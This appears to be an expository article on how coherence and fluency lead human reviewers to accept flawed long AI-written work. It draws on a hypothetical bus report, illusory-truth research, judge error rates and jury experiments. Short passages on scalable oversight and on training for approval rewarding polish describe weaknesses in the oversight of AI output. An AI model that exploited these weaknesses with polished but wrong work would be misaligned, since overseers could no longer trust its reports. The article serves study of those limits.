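# Coherence as a Misleading Cue When Humans Judge Long AI-Produced Work

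## Coherence, fluency and correctness in long AI-produced work

People who review a long document rarely check every claim. They check some and judge the rest partly by how well the text reads and whether its parts agree with one another. Reviewers do the same with the research reports, mathematical papers and large amounts of software code that AI models now write. This sometimes helps them, because careless work often reads badly, but it sometimes leads them to accept work that is wrong.

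In a hypothetical example, a city asks an AI model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the model writes a 30-page report. Page 4 says each bus drives 60,000 kilometres a year, but the figure in the transit agency's records is 40,000. Every later page uses the wrong figure consistently. On page 11, the model assumes a saving of €0.50 per kilometre and calculates a yearly saving of €30,000 per bus. On page 19, it divides the extra purchase price of €240,000 by that saving to get a payback time of eight years. On page 28, it recommends buying the electric buses because the city keeps its buses for ten years. With the correct distance, the payback time is twelve years, which is longer than the city keeps its buses, so the savings no longer justify buying.

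### What the bus report has and what it lacks

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together in logic, topic and structure, whether or not its claims are true. Fluency is how easy the text feels to read. Correctness is whether the claims are true, the reasoning is valid and the task is done, by some standard other than the judge's own impression. The bus report is coherent and may be fluent, but its recommendation is wrong.

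Linguists disagree about whether coherence lies in the text or in the reader's mind, but neither view requires a coherent text to be true. The handbook entry *Coherence* uses the term for the qualities of structure and design that lead readers to judge that "everything fits". Contributors to *Coherence in Spontaneous Text* place coherence in the reader's mind, but accept that readers largely agree on which of two texts is more coherent.

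AI researchers build the same separation into their scoring instructions. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) instructs the rater to ignore factual accuracy when scoring coherence but to mark down internal contradictions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) allows a factually wrong sentence to count as fluent if it reads smoothly. Its instruction also allows a dense scientific abstract to count as fully fluent, and *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defined fluency for its human raters as grammatical English. Psychologists, however, use "fluency" to mean the feeling of ease, so a grammatical abstract that most readers struggle through is not fluent for those readers in the psychologists' sense.

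Fluent text can also be incoherent. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a small check in which people rated explanations of answers to questions about images. They used one five-point scale for readability and another for coherence, meaning whether the explanation read as reasoning for the answer, right or wrong. Explanations that did not match their answer averaged 4.08 for readability and 1.88 for coherence, while explanations written to persuade averaged above 4.3 on both. There were only 11 or 12 items of each kind, and the raters agreed less about coherence than about readability.

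Coherence concerns how statements in a text relate to one another, while correctness depends largely on how they relate to facts outside it. A contradiction within a text reveals an error, but a text without contradictions can still be wrong. If page 4 gives 60,000 kilometres and page 19 gives 40,000 for the same buses in the same year, a reader can tell without looking anything up that at least one page is wrong. If both pages give 60,000, the reader learns only that the model used the same number twice. The city would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if the two figures had differed.

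Something similar happened in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model and withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one manuscript invalidated an argument, and with it a construction that the other two used. A reader could have checked every step of a dependent paper, found each one sound, and still accepted a result that relied on the invalid construction. The case illustrates how such errors spread, but does not show how common they are.

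### Why long work is harder to judge than a short answer

A short answer usually rests on a handful of claims that a reader can check with a search engine, but long work contains too many to check them all. For *FactReview* (2026), a project on reviewing papers with AI, annotators listed every claim in 60 research papers and found 7,300, or about 120 per paper. At ten minutes a claim, checking one paper would take about twenty hours, and ten minutes may be too low an estimate. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that a single long report written by an AI model after searching the web could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a difficult statement could take hours to settle. They also found that annotators' attention faded as the sessions went on.

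Conclusions in long work also depend on parts of the text many pages away. If a report uses a distance from page 4 to calculate a payback time on page 19, any error in the distance carries over to the payback time, and few readers still remember page 4 by the time they reach page 19.

How often AI models carry an early mistake through a document is less clear than the example might suggest. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) scored long outputs piece by piece against known answers and found the models more accurate early than late, as one would expect if errors build on errors. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced mistakes through the steps that AI research agents took and found that, in the OpenAI and Gemini systems, more than 57% of the errors that fed later errors arose in the first third of the work. In contrast,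 *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) falsified the first sentence of a generated biography, for instance by changing a birth date, and found that when the model continued, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by only 0.5%. These results may not conflict, because little in an actor's career depends on the exact date of birth, whereas nearly every number in the bus report depends on the distance.

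AI models also sometimes fail to keep a long text consistent. In the stories that researchers collected for *Lost in Stories* (2026), contradictions increased roughly in proportion to length. The correlation was strong for one 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and weaker for another, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attentive reader can at least find contradictions of this kind.

A commissioned report does not come with an answer key, because the client usually does not have the answers yet. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) proposed that a person write one beforehand, listing the questions a good report must answer and the acceptable answers to each. They wanted a human to write the key to avoid circularity between producing reports and evaluating them, and they treated accuracy and citations separately from fluency and coherence. They say the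 method is better suited to reports that inform an analyst than to reports that contain new analysis.

Software seems to be the exception, because programmers can run automatic tests, but even these are only a partial check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of software projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

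### Scoring a reviewer against ground truth

To measure how well someone judges long work, a researcher needs ground truth, an independent standard for scoring the judgment. It can be a known answer, a rerun experiment, a formal proof check or a planted error, which is a mistake the researcher inserts to see whether reviewers detect it. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells. Suppose that Ana and Ben review the same 100 reports, of which 80 are correct and 20 are flawed.

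| | Correct work (80 reports) | Flawed work (20 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | True positive: Ana 80, Ben 64 | False positive: Ana 0, Ben 16 |
| **Reviewer rejects** | False negative: Ana 0, Ben 16 | True negative: Ana 20, Ben 4 |

The false positive rate is the share of flawed work that a judge accepts as correct. Ana accepts none of the 20 flawed reports, a rate of 0%, and Ben accepts 16, a rate of 80%. Each of them accepts 80 of the 100 reports overall, and anyone who saw only that total would think them equally strict. But Ben accepts four reports in five whether they are correct or flawed, so his approval gives no information about whether a report is correct. An average score on a five-point scale has the same defect, because it does not show which reports got the high marks.

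Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Let θ be the share of work that is truly correct, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct piece, and q₀ the chance that the judge rejects a flawed one, so that the false positive rate is 1 − q₀. The share of all work that the judge accepts is then, on average,

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

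A researcher who knows only p cannot recover the three quantities on the right. A judge that accepts everything produces a perfect score of 1 whatever θ is. Lee and colleagues also work through a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect work and wrongly rejects 10% of correct work. If half of the work is correct, this judge accepts 60% of it, and if 90% is correct, it accepts 84%. Its score equals the true share of correct work only when that share is 75%.

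Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can also hide the problem when flawed work is rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI models, the newest from 2025, check feedback that AI models had written on students' Python programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

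Many researchers report instead how closely a judge agrees with human ratings. Such agreement shows whether the judge ranks work as a human would and leaves open what it misses, a point that *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes about AI judges. If the human raters themselves have a weakness for polished text, high agreement may mean only that the judge shares it. (In research on error detection the labels often flip: a "positive" there is a detected fault, so a missed fault counts as a false negative.)

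Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to label claims in AI-written reports on questions from the specialists' own fields. Among the claims they hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which they had made false. Working alone, the specialists reported high confidence but got 60.8% of the 143 right, about 87 claims. At most 23 of the 56 mistakes can concern true claims. So if a mistake on a planted error means that the specialist accepted it, the specialists accepted at least 33 and at most 56 of the 120 planted errors, a false positive rate between 27.5% and 47%. This rate applies to single claims that the specialists had been asked to examine, whereas someone reading a whole report must first notice which claims deserve examining.

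### What reviewers see, and who reviews

The city in the example receives a finished artifact, meaning the final product without the record of how the model made it. Papers, proofs and code changes can also be finished artifacts. The record of how the product was made, or work record, includes logs, code, data, intermediate results and discarded attempts. In the bus example, it might show that the model copied 60,000 from a web page about another city, which a reader could not discover from the 30 pages alone, however carefully they read them.

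The reviewer may also be an AI judge, a language model used to score, compare or criticise another model's output. AI judges cost little and work fast, but they make systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and to the position of an answer. Human and AI judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring each piece of work. A rubric can include accuracy, but that does not by itself give the judge a way to check it.

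Reviewers' verdicts can also shape the next model. Training for approval teaches a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters cannot tell polished work from correct work, this training can reward polish.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), they are needed when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They also report no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols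 in production. Proposals include debates between models and splitting a task into smaller pieces, but many still rely at some point on a judge who reads a text and forms an impression of it.

Cue validity is how strongly an observable feature, such as coherence, separates correct work from flawed work. It determines how much a reviewer's impression of a finished text reveals about its correctness. If flawed reports usually contradict themselves and correct ones do not, a reader who judges by coherence will do fairly well without checking any figures. But if flawed reports are as coherent as the bus report, that reader is in Ben's position.

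## How ease of reading raises judged truth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that readers rate a statement as somewhat more likely to be true when it reads easily. They often call this ease processing fluency. The effect occurs even when the ease comes from something with no bearing on truth, such as dark print or having seen the sentence a week earlier. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single sentences, but it still matters for long documents because a reviewer reading 30 well-written pages probably feels the same kind of ease.

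### The steps from ease to belief

Suppose a city official reads on page 4 of the bus report that each bus drives 60,000 kilometres a year, and reads it again on page 11. If the account in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) is right, the official processes the figure more easily the second time and feels that ease, but can't tell from the feeling what caused it. Unless the official remembers page 4, they are likely to attribute the ease to the statement itself, which then seems a little more likely to be true.

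Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, showed students 60 statements and, 15 minutes later, had them judge whether 120 statements were true, half of them old and half new. Students who knew nothing about the truth of the earlier statements took about 2.7 seconds to judge an old one and 3.6 seconds for a new one. They accepted about 74% of the old neutral statements as true, compared with 39% of the new ones.

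The faster answers suggest that repetition made the statements easier to process, but memory could still explain the verdicts. Someone who remembers hearing a claim before may treat the second encounter as further support for it. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) found evidence that such reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect. They played statements in a man's voice and a woman's voice and told listeners that everything one of the two said was false. Listeners later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard. If they had remembered who said what, they should have judged those statements true less often than new ones.

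Many things besides repetition make a text easier to process. Schwarz (2020) separates the ease of perceiving words from the ease of grasping what they mean. Reber and Unkelbach list clear print, rhyme, regular spelling and the coherence of a text, and report that people seem unable to tell these sources apart. If so, readers should find a coherent report easier to read and may believe it slightly more for that reason alone. (A competing account, the referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas a statement mentions.)

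### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated the illusory truth effect. They had college students rate the truth of plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some were false (the People's Republic of China dates from 1947). Twenty statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the other statements stayed level.

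More repetition raises belief further, but by less each time. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked for truth ratings a week later. The largest gain came from seeing a statement for the second time. In the first experiment, repeated statements averaged 4.49 on a six-point scale and new ones 3.76.

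Knowing the right answer does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) used false statements such as the claim that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised the truth ratings of such statements even among participants who correctly named the kilt in a separate question. A rating can rise and still stay on the "false" side of the scale, so this does not mean that most of these participants came to believe the statements.

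Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the size of the effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the spread of the ratings. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies published up to 2006. They found a difference of about 0.39 between ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and of 0.50 or slightly more between repeated and new statements.

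Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They suspected publication bias because an earlier review had found statistically significant results in 96% of studies of the effect, and because small studies in the new collection tended to report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if researchers left disappointing small studies unpublished. After correcting for this pattern, they estimated the effect at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. They judged only 43 of the studies to be at low risk of bias, mainly because few researchers had registered their plans in advance, but those 43 did not give reliably different results. Selective publication probably made the effect look larger than it is, but does not fully explain it.

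The pooled figure averages over large differences between studies. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for ordinary trivia statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. Repetition raised belief in false statements about as much as in true ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Information that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, although some of the studies behind that average used very different kinds of cue.

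The later effect also depended on what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 if they read the statement passively and 0.42 if they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. If they judged its truth straight away, the effect fell to 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. This is encouraging for reviewers, whose job is to ask whether claims are true. But the protection seems to wear off after about two days, and a reviewer who checks ten claims and skims the rest is reading most of the document passively.

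### Contrast and rhyme

If ease is what raises judged truth, making a statement easier to read should raise it even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in highly visible blue or red and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true more often than chance. The effect was small, at about 0.13 on the same standardised scale, roughly a third of the corrected figure for repetition. The result is therefore good evidence that ease of reading raises judged truth, although colour contrast has only a weak influence in practice.

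Changing a saying's wording so that it rhymes can make it seem more accurate. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked people how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than a non-rhyming version ending in "unmasks". The advantage of the rhyming sayings shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate poetic qualities from meaning.

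*The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999) reports an earlier version of the experiment by the same researchers, with 60 students and 30 sayings. On a nine-point scale of accuracy, the students rated the rhyming originals 6.38 on average and the two sets of altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students denied that rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, so they were evidently unaware of what had influenced them.

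Fluency may not explain this result, however. The students found the rhyming and altered sayings equally easy to understand, and the 1999 paper suggests that people treat what is beautiful as true. Some of the altered sayings were also awkward, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners" in place of "Great spenders are bad lenders". The statistical evidence was weaker across sayings than across students, so it is unclear how far the result extends beyond these 30 sayings. In The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, Jess Love describes the rhyme effect as only just large enough to be reliable.

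### Why people would trust ease at all

One explanation is that people have learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. They can feel whether a statement about lithium is easy to process even when they cannot directly tell whether it is true. If easy statements have usually turned out to be true in their experience, they come to rely on that feeling, much as they take dark clouds as a sign of rain. People should also be able to learn to interpret the feeling differently if this explanation is right, which can be tested.

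*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested whether training could reverse people's tendency to judge easily processed statements as true. The first of its three experiments reproduced the usual effect. In the second, participants trained on statements whose truth they already knew, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. For some participants, every easy-to-read training statement was true and every hard-to-read one was false. For others, it was the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure statements, and participants from the reversed training accepted the hard-to-read ones more often than the easy ones. In the third experiment, people who had learned from colour contrast that ease meant falsehood also became more suspicious of repeated statements, although their training had not involved repetition.

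*The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* reports a similar reversal in people's judgments of whether they had seen something before. Transfer from contrast to repetition is less certain. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, a reversal learned with colour contrast did not carry over to repetition when the experimenters varied the two independently. People also found the link between ease and truth harder to unlearn when the training used repetition. A reviewer who learns to distrust one source of reading ease might therefore still trust another.

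There is also some doubt about whether true statements feel easier to read than false ones. In a later series of experiments, participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but the difference disappeared when they did not know whether a statement was true. This suggests that ease of reading partly reflects what a reader already believes, which would make it least useful for claims in a report that the reviewer cannot judge from their own knowledge.

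Reber and Unkelbach nevertheless argue that people are justified in relying on ease. They consider only statements that a person has met before. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an easy statement is true is

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)].

They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy, so the terms for ease cancel and the right-hand side reduces to P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. If that share is above one half, judging easy statements true is more accurate than tossing a coin. In their example, a person has encountered 90 true statements and 10 false ones and judges 60% of each kind to be true. That person is right about 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones, or 58 out of 100.

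This defence is of little use to a reviewer. The person in the illustration accepts six of the ten false statements, a false positive rate of 60%, and accepts true statements at the same rate. This person's approval, like Ben's approval of the 100 reports, does not separate true from false. All the benefit comes from the high share of true statements.

Repetition can help separate true statements from false ones if one counts every possible statement, including the false ones that nobody ever makes. A referee of the paper gave an example in which one possible statement in 1,000 is true, a third of the true ones have become easy to process, and only one in 1,000 of the false ones has. An easy statement then has a one in four chance of being true, which is 250 times the starting figure. But a person or a model has already made every claim in the bus report. Reber and Unkelbach also point out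 that a pyramid has only one true height and any number of false ones, so people should hear the true height more often. This does not help with the bus report, where the model repeated the wrong distance throughout.

### People who resist, and readers who discount

Some people believe statements less when they are repeated. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, reanalysed eight data sets with 1,105 participants and found strong evidence in five of them that at least some participants truly showed this reverse effect. They estimated the proportion at around 20% in those five sets, but warn against taking this figure too literally because it depends partly on their statistical assumptions. At odds of three to one, they could classify only 1.3% of individual participants as showing the reverse effect and 69% as showing the usual one, with the rest undecided. They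 speculate that some people have learned from experience to associate ease of processing with falsehood.

It is hard to predict who is most susceptible. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, found a larger effect among people who dislike ambiguity and want quick answers, but earlier researchers studying the same trait found no link. Ye and colleagues report that cognitive ability makes little difference and that the effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate.

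Readers can also discount the feeling of ease if they have another explanation for it. Stump and colleagues told one group, falsely, that images flashed too briefly to notice might affect how they felt. That group showed a smaller truth effect, presumably because they attributed some of the pleasant feeling to the images. The caution about rhyme may have worked in a similar way. Unkelbach and colleagues compare the feeling to seeing depth in converging lines on paper. Viewers who know the page is flat still see the depth, but they don't have to act on it.

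When Unkelbach and colleagues told another group of students that all the earlier statements were false, the group accepted only about 17% of the old neutral statements and 58% of the new ones. The students could have recognised the old statements and rejected them for that reason, so the result is better evidence about memory than about discounting. It does show that people can treat familiarity as a reason for disbelief when they know that the familiar statements are false. Reviewers of AI-written work rarely have such clear information.

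Printing AI reports in hard-to-read fonts is not a promising way to make readers think more carefully. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes work by Alter in which people who read questions in difficult fonts reconsidered their first answers more often and did better. But Meyer and colleagues (2015) looked for an improvement in reasoning in larger samples and did not find one. Antes and colleagues add that people may remember material in odd fonts better because it stands out.

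### From trivia to a 30-page report

Antes and colleagues point out that most researchers have varied ease of reading in isolated statements or headlines, and that it is unclear how much of the effect remains in connected text. Experimenters usually choose trivia so obscure that participants have little to judge by except the feeling of ease. An expert reviewer often knows something about the subject and can look up the rest. This should weaken the effect, although the kilt experiment suggests that knowledge will not remove it.

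The effect also depends on comparison. Dechêne and colleagues, in an experiment that Stump and colleagues cite, found it only when people judged easy and difficult statements mixed together. An AI model tends to write all 30 pages of a report equally smoothly, so ease of reading may not make any one claim seem truer than those around it. It could still make the whole report seem truer than a clumsier one from a human consultant, but experiments on single sentences cannot show whether it does.

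Long documents contain a lot of repetition. A report typically states its main conclusion in the summary, argues for it in the body and restates it at the end, usually in different words. Ye and colleagues found that paraphrased repetition raised judged truth at least as much as verbatim repetition, though they had only 16 estimates for paraphrase. In a study by Koch and Zerback that Hassan and Barber describe, people read a newspaper interview that stated between one and seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition made the claim more believable, but readers also took it as an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A report that repeats its conclusion too insistently might provoke the same resistance. A distance that recurs across calculations probably would not, because the repetition doesn't seem meant to persuade.

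Participants in these studies also judged one sentence at a time, whereas the city official has to judge the whole report. Believing each of a hundred claims slightly more could add up to a lot of misplaced confidence. It could also make no difference, if the official happens to check the one distance that the rest of the report depends on.

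## How a consistent account raises confidence

The eight-year payback time on page 19 of the bus report follows from earlier pages, and the city official can check the arithmetic, so the figure does not look like an isolated claim. Ease of reading may make each page slightly more believable, but the fit between pages can also persuade. Psychologists have studied fit within single statements, where it depends on what a person already knows, and in larger bodies of evidence that people try to turn into one explanation.

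### Links in memory

*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposes, as an alternative to the fluency account, that people judge truth by the coherence of what a statement brings to mind. A statement's words activate memories of the things they refer to, which the theory calls references. These memories may support one another, conflict, or have no connection. The more references a statement has, and the more coherently they connect, the truer it seems. Reading a statement also creates connections between its parts, so it seems truer the next time.

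*The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) illustrates the theory with the statement "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey". Many readers vaguely know that condors are very large and that California has large birds of prey. These memories fit the word "largest", so the statement feels right. If the bird is the California Sparrow Hawk instead, readers still have a memory for every part of the sentence, but sparrows and hawks do not suggest great size, so the statement feels wrong. Both statements are false, because the Andean condor is larger. Vague knowledge makes the first statement convincing but is not enough to establish whether it is true.

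Repetition matters most when a claim links ideas the reader hasn't yet connected. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, give the example of a claim that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most people already connect the highway with roads but may never have connected it with "longest". Reading the claim once creates that connection, so the whole sentence fits together better on the second reading. Riesthuis and Woods see the theory as an attempt to explain why easily processed statements seem true, so it need not replace the fluency account.

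In their first three experiments, Unkelbach and Rom found that the number and coherence of a statement's references both influenced how true people judged it to be. In the fourth, people also judged new statements truer if these shared references with statements they had seen before. According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber argue that a repeated statement must keep its meaning to seem truer, and that connecting the same words inconsistently produces no gain. Zhou and Ding (2025) report in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* that the gain extends to statements readers can infer from the original.

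The sense that things fit together may be only a feeling of ease. Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, tested this with 35 depressed patients and 35 healthy people, who briefly saw sets of three words. Some sets had a hidden connection, such as "deep, salt, foam", all related to the sea. Even when participants could not name the connecting word, they called about half of the connected sets coherent, compared with about 30% of the unconnected ones. Showing the words in higher contrast, which makes them easier to read, did not significantly change these judgments. Earlier experiments had found that contrast did change them, and 70 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

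### Confidence without accuracy

A reviewer who feels certain that a figure is right has less reason to look it up than one who thinks it is probably right. Stump and colleagues cite earlier research in which more confident people looked for less additional information. They examined confidence in 29,490 judgments by 247 German students, taken from two earlier experiments and a new one.

Students first sorted obscure statements, such as the claim that Bob Dylan works part-time as a winemaker, by topic. Ten minutes later, they judged whether 30 of these statements and 30 new ones were true, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 6. Confidence was between 0.62 and 0.75 points higher for repeated statements. A week later, with a different selection of statements, the difference was between 0.15 and 0.30 points. In the ten-minute test, repetition raised confidence even when students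 judged the statement false.

Students were also more confident when they judged a new statement true than when they judged one false. The difference was a little over a quarter of a point in two of the three data sets and was not reliable in the third. Students were most confident about repeated statements that they judged true. These results did not vary systematically with whether a statement was actually true, so the extra confidence did not reflect extra accuracy.

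Repetition affected confidence in all three data sets, although they come from the same research group. The role of coherence is much less certain, because the researchers did not vary how well the parts of a statement fitted together, and the two bird statements were only an illustration. They inferred that vague knowledge supporting a statement makes it seem true and also raises confidence, but they call this explanation speculative. Students who had no idea may also have answered "false" by default, which would produce a similar gap. To support the broader idea, Stump and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 claim that people's confidence "depends mostly on the quality of the story they can tell". Single sentences are a poor test of that claim because they contain hardly any story.

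### Jurors and the order of evidence

Jurors in a trial may hear evidence for days, from witnesses who each know part of what happened and who do not testify in the order of events. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors organize this evidence into a story. They connect it through causes and intentions and fill gaps with their own knowledge of how people behave. Then they compare the story with the possible verdicts and choose the verdict that fits best. In this model, the evidence affects the verdict indirectly, through the story.

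In the model, a story is coherent if it is complete, consistent and plausible. This is broader than coherence within a text, because plausibility depends on what the juror already believes about the world. Jurors should be most confident when their story is coherent, no other coherent story competes with it, and it matches a verdict well.

Pennington and Hastie had already found that jurors' stories matched their verdicts, but the jurors could have chosen a verdict first and made up a story to justify it. To test whether stories influence verdicts, the researchers played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements from the prosecution and 50 from the defence. Every student heard the same statements, but in different orders. For each side, the statements followed either the order of the original events (story order) or the order in which witnesses had presented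 them (witness order). The table gives the percentage of students who chose "guilty".

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The side that was easier to follow as a story had a large advantage. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only 32 or 33 students, and the 47-percentage-point gap between the highest and lowest groups has a margin of error of about 21 points. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

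Students were most confident when they heard both sides in story order, whichever verdict they chose. The researchers had not predicted this, and it fits poorly with their idea that two coherent stories leave a juror uncertain. These students were also no more likely to agree with each other. Whichever verdict was right, at least 41% of them got it wrong, compared with at least 37% of those who heard both sides in witness order.

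*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes later, unpublished experiments in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement prepared them for the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it prepared them for the defence's. Hastie also considers trials in which the defence offers no story and only attacks the prosecution's. Jurors then construct a single story, and their confidence depends on how coherent it is and how well it matches the verdict. The city official is in much the same position, with only one account of the buses. Hastie adds that a weak defence story is worse than none, but the evidence for this is thin. Conviction rates were 48–54% with a weak story and 42–45% without one, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

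The story model is still influential. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a comparison of jury procedures, lists it among the accounts of jurors' decisions that researchers consider most accurate. However, the story-order experiment used only one trial and 130 students, and no direct replication appears to have been published.

A related experiment suggests that people weigh evidence differently when they judge it as a set rather than piece by piece. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence, and varied which side came first. People who gave a judgment after every piece favoured the side they heard last, putting the final probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The order made no reliable difference for people who judged each side's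 evidence as a set. This may be because they built an overall explanation, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person should have concluded from those answers. Piece-by-piece judgments came close to the calculated values. Among people who judged whole sets and heard the defence last, the average final judgment was 50%, while their own assessments implied 63%. Judging the evidence as a whole removed the effect of order, but at least in this group it also made conclusions less consistent with people's own assessments of the evidence.

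A coherent arrangement can also help people judge well, because evidence in a sensible order is easier to understand. *Diverging Decisions?* describes a study in which mock jurors made decisions more in line with the evidence when they received it as a chronological narrative than when it was divided by legal issue. The danger in the 1987 experiment arose because one side told its story in order and the other did not.

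### Agreement, one-sided evidence and added detail

Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "illusion of validity" for the unwarranted confidence people feel when the information they have fits their prediction well. This confidence can persist even when people know the information predicts poorly. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they asked people to predict students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told people that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that scores were closely related in one pair and not in the other. People were more confident when they predicted from the related pair.

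They should have been less confident. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the share of the variation in grades that the pair can predict is

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ).

Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. Two unrelated tests together predict 32% of the variation in the outcome, while two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other predict only about 18%. If they correlate perfectly, the pair predicts 16%, the same as one test alone. Related tests agree more often, which feels like confirmation, but the second test mostly repeats the first. Similarly, the later pages of the bus report agree with page 4 because they repeat its distance.

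Information can also fit together well because some of it is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, gave students the background facts of legal disputes. Some students then read one side's arguments, while others read both sides'. All predicted how a jury that had heard both sides would decide. Those who had read one side knew they were missing the other and could have guessed much of it, yet their predictions favoured the side they had read. They were also more confident than the students who had read both sides, and generally less accurate. Asking them to consider the strength of the other side's case reduced the bias but did not remove it.

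The aptitude-test and one-sided-evidence experiments are decades old and used hypothetical cases. The conjunction fallacy has a much stronger record of replication. People commit it when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because for any A and B

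P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the second factor cannot be greater than 1.

Forecasters made the same mistake about world events. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion makes the account more convincing by giving a reason for the suspension, even though the account now requires both events to happen.

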